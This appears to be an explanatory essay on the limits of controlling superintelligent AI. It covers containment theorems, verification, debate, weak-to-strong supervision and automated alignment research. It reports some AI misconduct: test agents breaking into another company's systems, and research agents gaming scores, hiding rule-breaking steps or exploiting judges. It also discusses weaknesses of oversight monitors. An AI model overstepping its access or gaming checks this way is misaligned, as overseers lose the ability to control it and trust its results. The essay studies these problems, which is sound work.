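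The proof works only if the order refers to itself. A system can obey an order to disobey the *next* order. But no person, animal or machine can comply with "Do not carry out this order", so no system can obey every sentence that has the form of an order.

An overseer loses almost nothing if a system can't obey self-contradictory orders. A system that carried out every consistent order and pointed out the contradiction in the others would be as obedient as anyone could reasonably want. Calculators are no less useful because they can't divide by zero. Conflicts between orders that are sensible on their own, such as "Stay with the patient" and "Fetch the doctor", are much more common, but people can decide in advance which order takes priority.

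### Whether control needs understanding

Yampolskiy also argues that people cannot control what they cannot model. He bases this on the work of Ashby, the pioneer of control theory who denied that any machine organises itself. Ashby's *law of requisite variety* limits what a regulator with few responses can achieve.

Suppose the temperature outside a garden shed is always a whole number of degrees from 0 to 7, and a heater can either be off or warm the shed by one degree. At either setting, different outside temperatures produce different temperatures in the shed. Each shed temperature can therefore come about in at most two ways, once with the heater off and once with it on. So eight outside temperatures must lead to at least 8 / 2 = 4 shed temperatures. The owner can achieve this minimum by turning the heater on whenever the outside temperature is even:

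| Outside | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater | on | off | on | off | on | off | on | off |
| Shed | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

In general, if each response leads from different disturbances to different outcomes, then

number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses.

In bits, this is log₂ 8 − log₂ 2 = 3 − 1 = 2, or four outcomes. The owner would need a heater with eight settings to keep the shed at a single temperature.

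A regulator also needs information about what it is responding to. Ashby pointed out that many regulators get this information only from errors in the quantity they are supposed to keep constant. A thermostat, for example, reacts to changes in room temperature. If it kept the temperature perfectly steady, it would have nothing to react to, so its control can never be perfect.

In the law, every outcome counts as different, but an overseer can treat many outcomes as equally acceptable. A person with a handful of responses is therefore not necessarily in a hopeless position, even though a superintelligence would have an astronomical number of internal states. If the owner of the shed only wants to stop the pipes from freezing, she can leave the heater on all winter. The shed then stays between 1 and 8 degrees, and she needs one response and no thermometer. Similarly, a rider controls a horse's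 direction and speed and leaves the position of each leg to the horse.

The law also assumes that the same response to different disturbances always produces different outcomes. Cutting the power to a computer, for example, violates this assumption because it turns the computer off regardless of what it was calculating. This one response therefore covers all of the computer's internal states, provided that the system does not prevent people from cutting the power.

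The comparison with riding makes control look somewhat easier than it is, though. People have ridden horses for thousands of years and know which variables matter, and a horse does not study its rider's habits to get around them. With a new kind of system, an overseer might regulate the wrong variable. For example, anyone who monitored KataGo by its estimated chance of winning would usually have seen nothing wrong until just before it lost its ring of stones.

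A related theorem that Ashby and Roger Conant published in 1970 seems to show that control does require understanding. Yampolskiy quotes their conclusion that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". He takes this to mean that people would have to model a superintelligence to control it.

Conant and Ashby count a regulator as successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. A regulator that sometimes responds to the same state of the system in two different ways would do better to stick to one of them if they lead to different outcomes, and gains nothing from the variation if they lead to the same outcome. So in the simplest of the best regulators, the state of the system determines the response, and Conant and Ashby call this relation a model.

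Critics of the theorem, such as the AI researcher John Wentworth, object that this is a very weak sense of "model". The rule for the shed's heater satisfies it, because the outside temperature determines whether the heater is on. Even leaving the heater on all winter satisfies it if the owner cares only about the pipes, since a response that never changes is trivially determined by the state. Neither policy requires knowing why the weather changes. The theorem also describes the best possible regulators, but an overseer may need only an adequate one.

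An overseer still needs enough information to know when to intervene in the things that matter. Ideally, a program would inspect any AI system in advance and predict whether it will do harm, but a mathematical proof shows that nobody can write such a program.

### The containment theorem

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) presented the proof, and the 2021 journal version brought it to a much wider audience. The proof relies on the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given program with a given input will eventually stop or run for ever.

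It is easy to predict that a program that prints one word and ends will stop, and that a program that only repeats its first step will run forever. It is harder to predict whether a program will stop if it searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. That program stops only if Goldbach's conjecture, unproven since 1742, is false. A general method for predicting whether programs stop would settle this question and many others.

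Turing proved in 1936 that no method can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose a program called Halts could always do this. Someone could then write another program, Contrary, that runs Halts on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of what Halts predicts. If Halts predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs for ever, and if Halts predicts that Contrary will run for ever, it stops. Halts is therefore wrong about Contrary, so no program can always predict correctly. Computer scientists call such a problem *undecidable*, meaning that no single algorithm can answer it correctly for every input.

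Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to harm:

1. Suppose a program called Harm could always tell whether running a program *R* on an input *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and then does something that harms people.
3. *T* has no contact with the outside world, so running it hurts nobody. HaltHarm therefore does harm if *T* stops, and only if *T* stops.
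4. By running Harm on HaltHarm, anyone could find out whether *T* stops on *I*. This would work for every *T* and *I*, which contradicts Turing's result.
5. So no program can do what Harm was supposed to do.

For example, if *T* searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, HaltHarm is dangerous only if the conjecture is false, so Harm would have to determine whether the conjecture is true.

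The proof is correct, and the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice had already published a more general one in 1953. *Rice's theorem* holds that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard proof, which works much like HaltHarm. For example, suppose an algorithm could decide whether any given program doubles the number it receives. We could then give the algorithm a program that first runs *T* on *I* and then doubles the number it received. That program doubles numbers if *T* stops and never gives an answer if *T* does not, so the algorithm could be used to solve the halting problem. The theorem covers only what programs do, not how they are written, so it is still easy to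 decide whether a program has more than a hundred lines.

No general algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program plays Go well, but people found out that KataGo does by letting it play. Alfonseca and colleagues infer that people might not even know when a superintelligent machine had arrived, because no general algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program displays superintelligence. That doesn't follow, because people can test a particular machine without such an algorithm.

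### From every program to one machine

A theorem that no procedure can check every program does not rule out a proof about a particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, makes this point by noting that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable.

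One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples turned out to support CSER. A *busy beaver* is a simple machine that writes as many symbols as any machine of its size can before it stops. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that nobody knew the answer even for machines with five internal states, because nobody could tell whether about 40 remaining candidates would ever stop. The best machine known wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 an online collaboration made up largely of amateurs settled the question by proving that no five-state machine runs for longer than that and then stops, and they checked the proof by computer. So people can solve particular cases of a problem that is undecidable in general. But this case took decades, even though a five-state machine has only ten instructions.

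Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the objection about particular programs. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program on any input, and that at least one of the actions available to it harms people. This makes their argument stronger than the comparison with Pythagoras suggests. For example, a single machine could read a program from its surroundings, run it, and do something harmful if the program stops. Even for this one machine, no method can predict what it will do for every program it might read.

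CSER answers that engineers could build an AI system that does not run arbitrary programs in this way. People, like Turing's clerk, could also in principle carry out any program, but they do not run every program they come across and commit murder if it halts. The assumption is about what a system can compute, but the proof works only if the system's harmful actions depend on the result of an arbitrary computation.

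A web browser can run almost any program that a page contains, and nobody can predict for every page whether that program will stop. But the browser keeps the program away from the rest of the computer, so users do not need to know whether it will stop unless the browser has a fault. An overseer could in principle let a superintelligence think freely while keeping its calculations separate from its actions in the same way, although the system might look for faults in the barrier.

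The result has often sounded broader than it is. The Max Planck Society, the German research organisation that employed two of the researchers, announced it under the title *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. The journal version is more careful. It claims that *total* containment is impossible and adds that, in the best case, people would have to accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but not zero. If an overseer could make the error rate as small as they liked, few people would call that a loss of control. Alfonseca has also been modest about the theorem's importance, saying it would be "just a theoretical exercise" if nobody ever built artificial general intelligence, as Yuan (2021) reported for the technology site Synced.

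More recently, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) made a similar argument in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*. They use undecidability to argue that perfect alignment and full control are mathematically unattainable for sufficiently general systems, and propose relying instead on AI agents with different goals to keep one another in check. To test this, they had language models debate ten ethical topics and measured how far dissenting agents shifted the others' opinions. The open models shifted more than the proprietary ones. This shows that some models are easier to influence, but it is weak evidence that a mixture of such agents would restrain a dangerous one.

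### A checker that may refuse

Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act when there isn't. The theorem rules out a checker that always does both. It doesn't rule out a checker that only has to meet the first requirement, since one that blocks every program never lets a harmful one through.

A more useful checker would clear the programs it could prove safe within, say, an hour and refuse the rest. HaltHarm would not defeat it, because the checker would refuse to run HaltHarm if it could not prove within the hour that *T* runs for ever.

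Such a checker would refuse some safe programs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) argues that this is unavoidable for anyone who uses a finite set of rules to decide what AI agents may do. More computing power would not remove the underlying limit. Even a machine that could answer every ordinary halting question could not solve the halting problem for machines like itself, so a superintelligent checker would face a version of the same limit.

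How much it matters that the checker refuses some safe programs depends on which ones it refuses. Nobody will miss contrived programs like HaltHarm, but if the checker also refuses nearly everything a company would want from a superintelligence, the company will be tempted to switch it off. The theorems do not show how many useful safe programs the checker would refuse.

Testing cannot replace proof here. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that a single input that breaks a program shows it is unsafe, but no number of failed attempts to break it shows it is safe, because the next input might succeed. An overseer could not rely on a list of known dangerous programs either. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) notes that anyone can turn a program into infinitely many others that compute the same thing, for example by adding parts that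 never run.

### Machines that people design to be checkable

Engineers usually design programs so that someone can check whether they are safe, rather than writing arbitrary programs and then trying to find out. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) recommends building AI this way, by starting with parts that have a proven property and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

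One pass through an ordinary neural network consists of a fixed number of additions, multiplications and similar operations, so it always stops. If its input has *L* bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and in principle somebody could test them all. In practice there are too many, even for short inputs. About 37 characters of text take up 300 bits, and 2³⁰⁰ is far greater than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

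Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the outputs. A second program, the judge, examines each output before it takes effect and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system never does anything the judge would reject, even if nobody understands the network.

The guarantee weakens when the network is part of an agent that acts repeatedly, taking the results of each action as new input. The loop might never end, and a judge that examines outputs one at a time might approve a hundred small purchases that together amount to something it would have rejected. Melo and colleagues propose forcing the system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. An earlier version of their paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), suggests allowing only about 32 final states, so that specialists could study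 each one.

A system that is guaranteed to stop can still do harm, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge despite their title. HaltHarm, for example, is dangerous exactly when *T* stops. The guarantee makes questions about a system's behaviour decidable, including whether it does harm.

Some people object to the whole debate because real computers have finite memory, so undecidability does not strictly apply to them. A computer with 3 bits of memory has only eight possible states. If it is still running after eight steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and without new input it will loop forever. Melo and colleagues accept this but reply that a computer with a million bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, so nobody could wait for the answer. They are right, and their reply also shows that undecidability itself matters little, because an overseer has the same problem with a question that would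 take longer than the age of the universe to answer as with one that no algorithm can answer.

*Guaranteed safe AI* is a broader programme of this kind. According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), it has three components: a *world model* that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. For a robot arm in a factory, the world model might describe how the arm and the workers can move. The specification might be that the arm never touches anyone while moving faster than walking pace, and the verifier might prove that the chance of a violation is below one in a million per year.

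The guarantee is only as good as the world model. The model should cover every effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where possible, it should be conservative. If the factory's model leaves out the possibility that a worker trips, the guarantee may not hold when one does. Such a model is feasible for a robot arm, but nobody has one for everything a superintelligence might do to an economy or an ecosystem.

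Yampolskiy doubts that any guarantee would last. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including Yampolskiy. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. He adds that a system able to modify itself could store some of its code elsewhere, where no proof about the original code would cover it.

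Small risks accumulate. A system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year has only about a 37% chance of getting through a century without one (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). At 0.1% a year, its chance of avoiding one is about 90%. This is a reason to want very small risks, but it also shows that imperfect guarantees can be very useful. Yampolskiy's point about hidden code is a serious problem for a proof that covers only the system's original program, but less of a problem for a filter on the system's actions. The filter works the same way wherever the code is, as long as every action has to pass through it.

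### Useful work and the meaning of harm

Alfonseca and colleagues do not think restrictions of this kind would solve the problem. They accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. But people want superintelligence for issues such as epidemics, poverty and climate change. The researchers think a system that could help with those would need powerful sensors, a fully general programming language and the state of the world as its input, and that existing verification methods could not handle such a system.

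The general programming language is not really an obstacle, since engineers have verified complicated programs, including an operating system, by writing them with verification in mind. The input is a bigger obstacle, because nobody can list the states of the world. But the reply leaves out the option of restricting what a system does rather than what it thinks about. When OpenAI's agents produced their Lean proof of the Navier–Stokes result, people could check the proof without verifying anything about the agents. No program can check a plan for ending an epidemic, though, and people have to act on it to find out whether it works.

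An overseer would also have to define harm, which may be harder than anything the theorem describes. The proof simply assumes an action called HarmHumans. In practice, a vaccination campaign might save 10,000 people and cause serious reactions in three. Whether it harms people depends on how one weighs those effects, and blocking it would lead to 10,000 deaths. Melo and colleagues have the same difficulty with their judge, and say that defining the judge is the main obstacle to using their filter.

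Specifications also tend to go wrong in ways that the people who write them did not foresee. Alfonseca and colleagues recall *The Monkey's Paw*, a 1902 story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in an accident at work. A verifier that checked only whether he got the money would have accepted this outcome. A proof would then establish the wrong property, as with the mistaken definition of an even number, even if every question about the program were decidable.

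### Intelligence and power

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the debate focuses too much on a system's intelligence and that people should worry instead about its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They think people can keep control by preventing systems from gaining power as they become more capable. A highly intelligent system can do little without access to money, laboratories or weapons. They favour familiar engineering methods such as monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the access its task requires.

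This fits the containment theorem well. HaltHarm is dangerous because its author gave it a harmful action to carry out, and without that action nobody would need to know whether *T* stops. The same point explains how people of ordinary ability can run organisations full of specialists who know far more than they do. For example, a company's directors can decide what its engineers may spend without understanding the engineers' work.

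The usual reply is that intelligence is a way to gain power. Yampolskiy quotes a writer who says people control tigers "not because we're stronger, but because we're smarter". But a clever person alone and unarmed in a tiger's enclosure is still in danger. People gained power over tigers by using their intelligence over thousands of years, with tools and each other's help. A superintelligence might need far less time, but it would still need some opportunity to act.

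The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is better evidence for the reply. OpenAI's test agents used their skill at breaking into computers to get into another company's systems, so their capability gave them power that nobody had granted. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that better isolation might have prevented the attack. But more capable agents will find flaws that less capable ones miss, so the isolation has to improve as the agents do.

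People may also hand over power willingly. Yampolskiy quotes the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, which describes how people could let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions become too complicated for people to make. By then, Kaczynski wrote, turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Narayanan and Kapoor's approach depends on people being willing to withhold access from systems that would usually use it well, even when their competitors grant it.

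Whether limits on power would be enough depends largely on whether people could recover if those limits failed. Koçak and colleagues compared Yampolskiy's reasoning with that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who expects gradual development to give people time to find countermeasures. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. If people could recover, overseers could tighten a system's permissions after each incident, as they do with other technologies. But they would have to get the permissions right beforehand if the first serious failure might be irreversible.

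## Whether people could judge work they could not do themselves

To set a system's permissions correctly before a serious failure, overseers have to judge its work before anyone acts on it. Developers already rely on such judgements when they train a system by rewarding answers that people rate highly. The system learns to produce what its raters approve of. It learns to do good work if the raters can tell good work from bad, but if they can't, they may reward wrong answers.

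Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult for people to evaluate directly *scalable oversight*. For example, raters might compare two summaries of a 300-page contract that they have no time to read. They will tend to prefer the clearer, more confident summary, so training on those preferences will produce clear, confident summaries whether or not they are accurate.

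### Finding and checking

It is often much easier to check an answer than to find it. In 1876 the French mathematician Édouard Lucas proved that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number, but his method did not reveal its factors. The American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented them in 1903:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays on the search. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check the result in an afternoon, without knowing how he found it.

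A ten-year economic plan has no such check. Economists can confirm that its budget adds up, but whether it will make people better off depends on how companies, foreign governments and millions of workers respond. Even after ten years, with the money already spent, economists would know only what happened under this plan and would have to estimate what would have happened under another.

Most work falls between these two cases. A programmer can test software on a thousand inputs and still miss the one that breaks it. The Lean proofs of 2026 are close to Cole's factors, because software can check them. For work closer to the economic plan, researchers have looked for ways to break one hard judgement into easier ones.

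### How a debate narrows a question

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge. The basic game has four steps:

1. Two systems receive the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. The judge decides which of them said the most useful true thing.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

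In a debate, the judge doesn't have to consider every argument that bears on the question. Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, and the judge prefers Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate now depends on a fact about passports, which the judge can look up.

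Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how far this narrowing can go. In a small version of their example, Alice claims there are seven primes between 0 and 15, when there are six. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks the half he thinks she has miscounted.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she divides it | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 in 0–7 and 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
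| 8–15 | 3 | 1 in 8–11 and 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 in 12–13 and 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 at 14 and 1 at 15 | 15 |

Alice has now claimed that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. Her counts had to add up at every step, so a false total always left a false count in one of the halves. If she had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false count to pursue. Each round halves the range, so a debate about all the numbers up to a trillion would need only about 40 rounds, and the judge would only have to check that the counts add up and whether a single number is prime.

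The general result comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Let *H* be a judge that can quickly decide whether a statement about a question *q* is true. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one system presents an answer *x*, it can convince the judge of anything for which

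there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) is true.

These are the problems known as NP, whose solutions are easy to check, like Cole's factors. If a second system may reply with an objection *y*, the condition becomes

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is true.

Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues show that if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than NP.

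The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move, and that the judge never makes a mistake about the final statement. The debaters must also be able to show the judge the relevant facts, so they can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody will ever reveal the result. For human judges, the method relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues describe the mathematics as an analogy and say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

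### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Imagine a debate in 1890 in which Alice claims that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. If it were not prime, it would have a divisor greater than 1 and no larger than its square root, about 12 billion. Alice splits these possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. Bob knows from Lucas's proof that the number is not prime, so one of her claims must be false, but he can't tell which without finding a factor. If he has to challenge one range, he will probably choose one that Alice is right about, and the judge will side with her.

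This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Alice can exploit it even if she doesn't know where the factor is either. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) notes that the problem arose naturally in earlier experiments and proposes different rules to deal with it.

Under these rules, Alice still divides up the claim, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and they debate that part. In the example, Bob could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no divisor. The remaining 0.1% chances, added across the thousand ranges, give one expected divisor, which fits what he knows. To beat him, Alice must find a range where his estimate is badly wrong, which she can't do unless she knows where the divisor is.

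Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a false claim while using about as much computing power as Alice. An honest Alice can win too, but only with a *stable* argument, in which small changes in the probabilities of the parts have little effect on the conclusion. Her argument from a thousand ranges is not stable, because tiny doubts about each range add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. If the number had been prime, her argument would have been correct but she would still have lost, so she would have needed a different proof. The method rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones.

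Three of the paper's authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an early version. The corrected theorem still depends on the judge being right about the small claims at the end, and only experiments can show how often people judge such claims correctly.

### What happened when people judged debates

In the first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels of the image, and two debating programs chose which pixels to reveal. Irving and colleagues report that debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

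Researchers then tested debate with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate such questions, and judges chose the right answer 84% of the time. They did so 74% of the time after *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

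These gains may have come largely from debaters quoting the right passages. That helps a judge who lacks information, but it might not help one who lacks ability. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues let weaker AI judges see the same material as the debaters, and the judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering alone.

People's existing beliefs are another obstacle. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested human judges on factual claims about COVID-19. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy reduced it by 1.3%.

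*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports the newest experiment, which had 507 participants and covered ten unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Most participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. A comparison group questioned a single AI adviser instead of reading a debate.

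| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate and decided alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then voted in groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| The same, with confident votes counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements after debate were statistically significant, but the small drop after consultancy was not. People who read the debate did not improve further by discussing it with others. Confidence helped predict accuracy. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. An overseer could act on the confident judgements and send the other cases for more work.

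This is evidence that debate can correct mistaken people, but it is far from showing that debate would make oversight safe. Individual judges were still wrong in 42% of cases, when guessing between the two statements would have been wrong half the time. The percentages imply that only about 90 people judged debates alone and about 80 questioned an adviser. The debaters knew more than the judges but were not superintelligent, and nobody had trained them to win. A system that had practised persuading people for millions of rounds might be better at finding their weaknesses.

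### When the judge is another AI

People could never judge all the debates that training would require, so developers would probably use AI judges for most of them. The judges would have to be systems people already trusted, so they might be weaker than the debaters. Results with AI judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. None of the three small open models tested improved significantly.

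In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer, a critic with the same abilities agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no real difference in the other two.

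In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, if the critic gave an input that made a program fail, the judge worked through that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less when it had a critic. A single critique helped about as much as a full debate, so the method would need less computation. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and these tasks have definite answers, unlike judging an economic plan.

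Results from a fixed gap in ability may not hold as the gap widens. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which found that oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger in four oversight games, including debate.

Most of these experiments use debate between finished models to help a judge, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models. Evidence on training has only begun to appear. Carro and colleagues describe *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) as the first evidence that debate training leads to less *reward hacking* than standard training on an AI judge's ratings. Reward hacking means earning reward in ways the developers did not intend. They also mention another 2026 study in which debate training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

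### Learning the right lesson from a weak teacher

Debate is meant to make the supervisor's verdicts more accurate. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether a strong system could learn correctly even from inaccurate verdicts. Nobody has a superhuman model to test, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superintelligence. The small model labelled examples, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained the large model on those labels. When the large model became more accurate than the small one, they called this *weak-to-strong generalisation*.

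To measure it, researchers compare the student with its teacher and with the same large model trained on correct labels. The *performance gap recovered* is

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

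Burns and colleagues found that a GPT-2-level model could train GPT-4 to perform close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This training closed much less of the gap between the two models' performance when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

A large student model can outperform its teacher because it may already represent the distinction the teacher is trying to convey. Similarly, a child who knows some arithmetic can learn from a textbook with scattered misprints, because the correct examples fit a pattern and the misprints do not. But if the book makes the same mistake every time, the mistake also forms a pattern, and the child could learn it. Human supervisors may well make systematic mistakes, such as preferring confident summaries, and a strong student model could learn to reproduce them very accurately.

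Later work raised the scores considerably in one setting. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents' best method also worked on other tasks, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. One of the agents' leading methods produced no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model.

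The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that held the correct answers and returned a PGR. Each student learned from a weak teacher, but the agents chose between methods using scores based on the correct answers. Nobody supervising a superintelligence could run such a server for a task that no person can judge. The result is therefore better evidence that AI agents can optimise a score than that people can supervise systems far more capable than themselves.

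Some agents also found ways to get a high score without solving the problem. One had the student ignore its teacher and choose the most common answer to a maths question, because that answer was usually right. Another ran the code it was supposed to evaluate and read off whether it worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these attempts. Anthropic warns that such tricks, and the agents' ideas in general, could become much harder for people to check, a prospect it calls "alien science".

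### AI systems that repair other AI systems

In a later project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten faults to fix in other models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small models. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one chip.

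Each fault had three to five benchmarks. An agent's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap its method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. If a method closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third, its ordinary average would be 53%, but its geometric mean would be zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving results on only the easiest benchmark.

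For all ten faults, the agents' top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the human proposals covered. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, and the AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of its lead could be luck.

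To catch cheating, a monitor read each method's code before the agent could run it, looking for forbidden data and for differences between the code and its written description. The researchers excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating. Some agents had resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and some had hidden a step that broke the rules. But the monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may share any blind spots they have. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that somebody noticed.

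### Who checks the checker

If people trust one AI system because another approved it, they need a reason to trust the system that gave the approval. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), examines a plan that would create a long chain of such approvals. In rough outline, people first establish that one generation of agents is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. Those agents help to show that the next, slightly more capable generation is safe, and that generation then helps to assess its successor. People do less of the work at each stage.

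Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tried to sabotage it or deceive anyone. Safety research includes many judgements that have no clear test and that people often get wrong, such as how much a result from a small model reveals about a large one. Agents trained on human feedback would learn to make these judgements in ways that reviewers accept, so the remaining mistakes would be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

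Combining the evidence is also difficult. If ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being wrong in a way that hides the flaw. The chance that they all miss it is then at least 5%, however many such studies the agents add. AI agents with the same weights and training data are particularly likely to share such assumptions.

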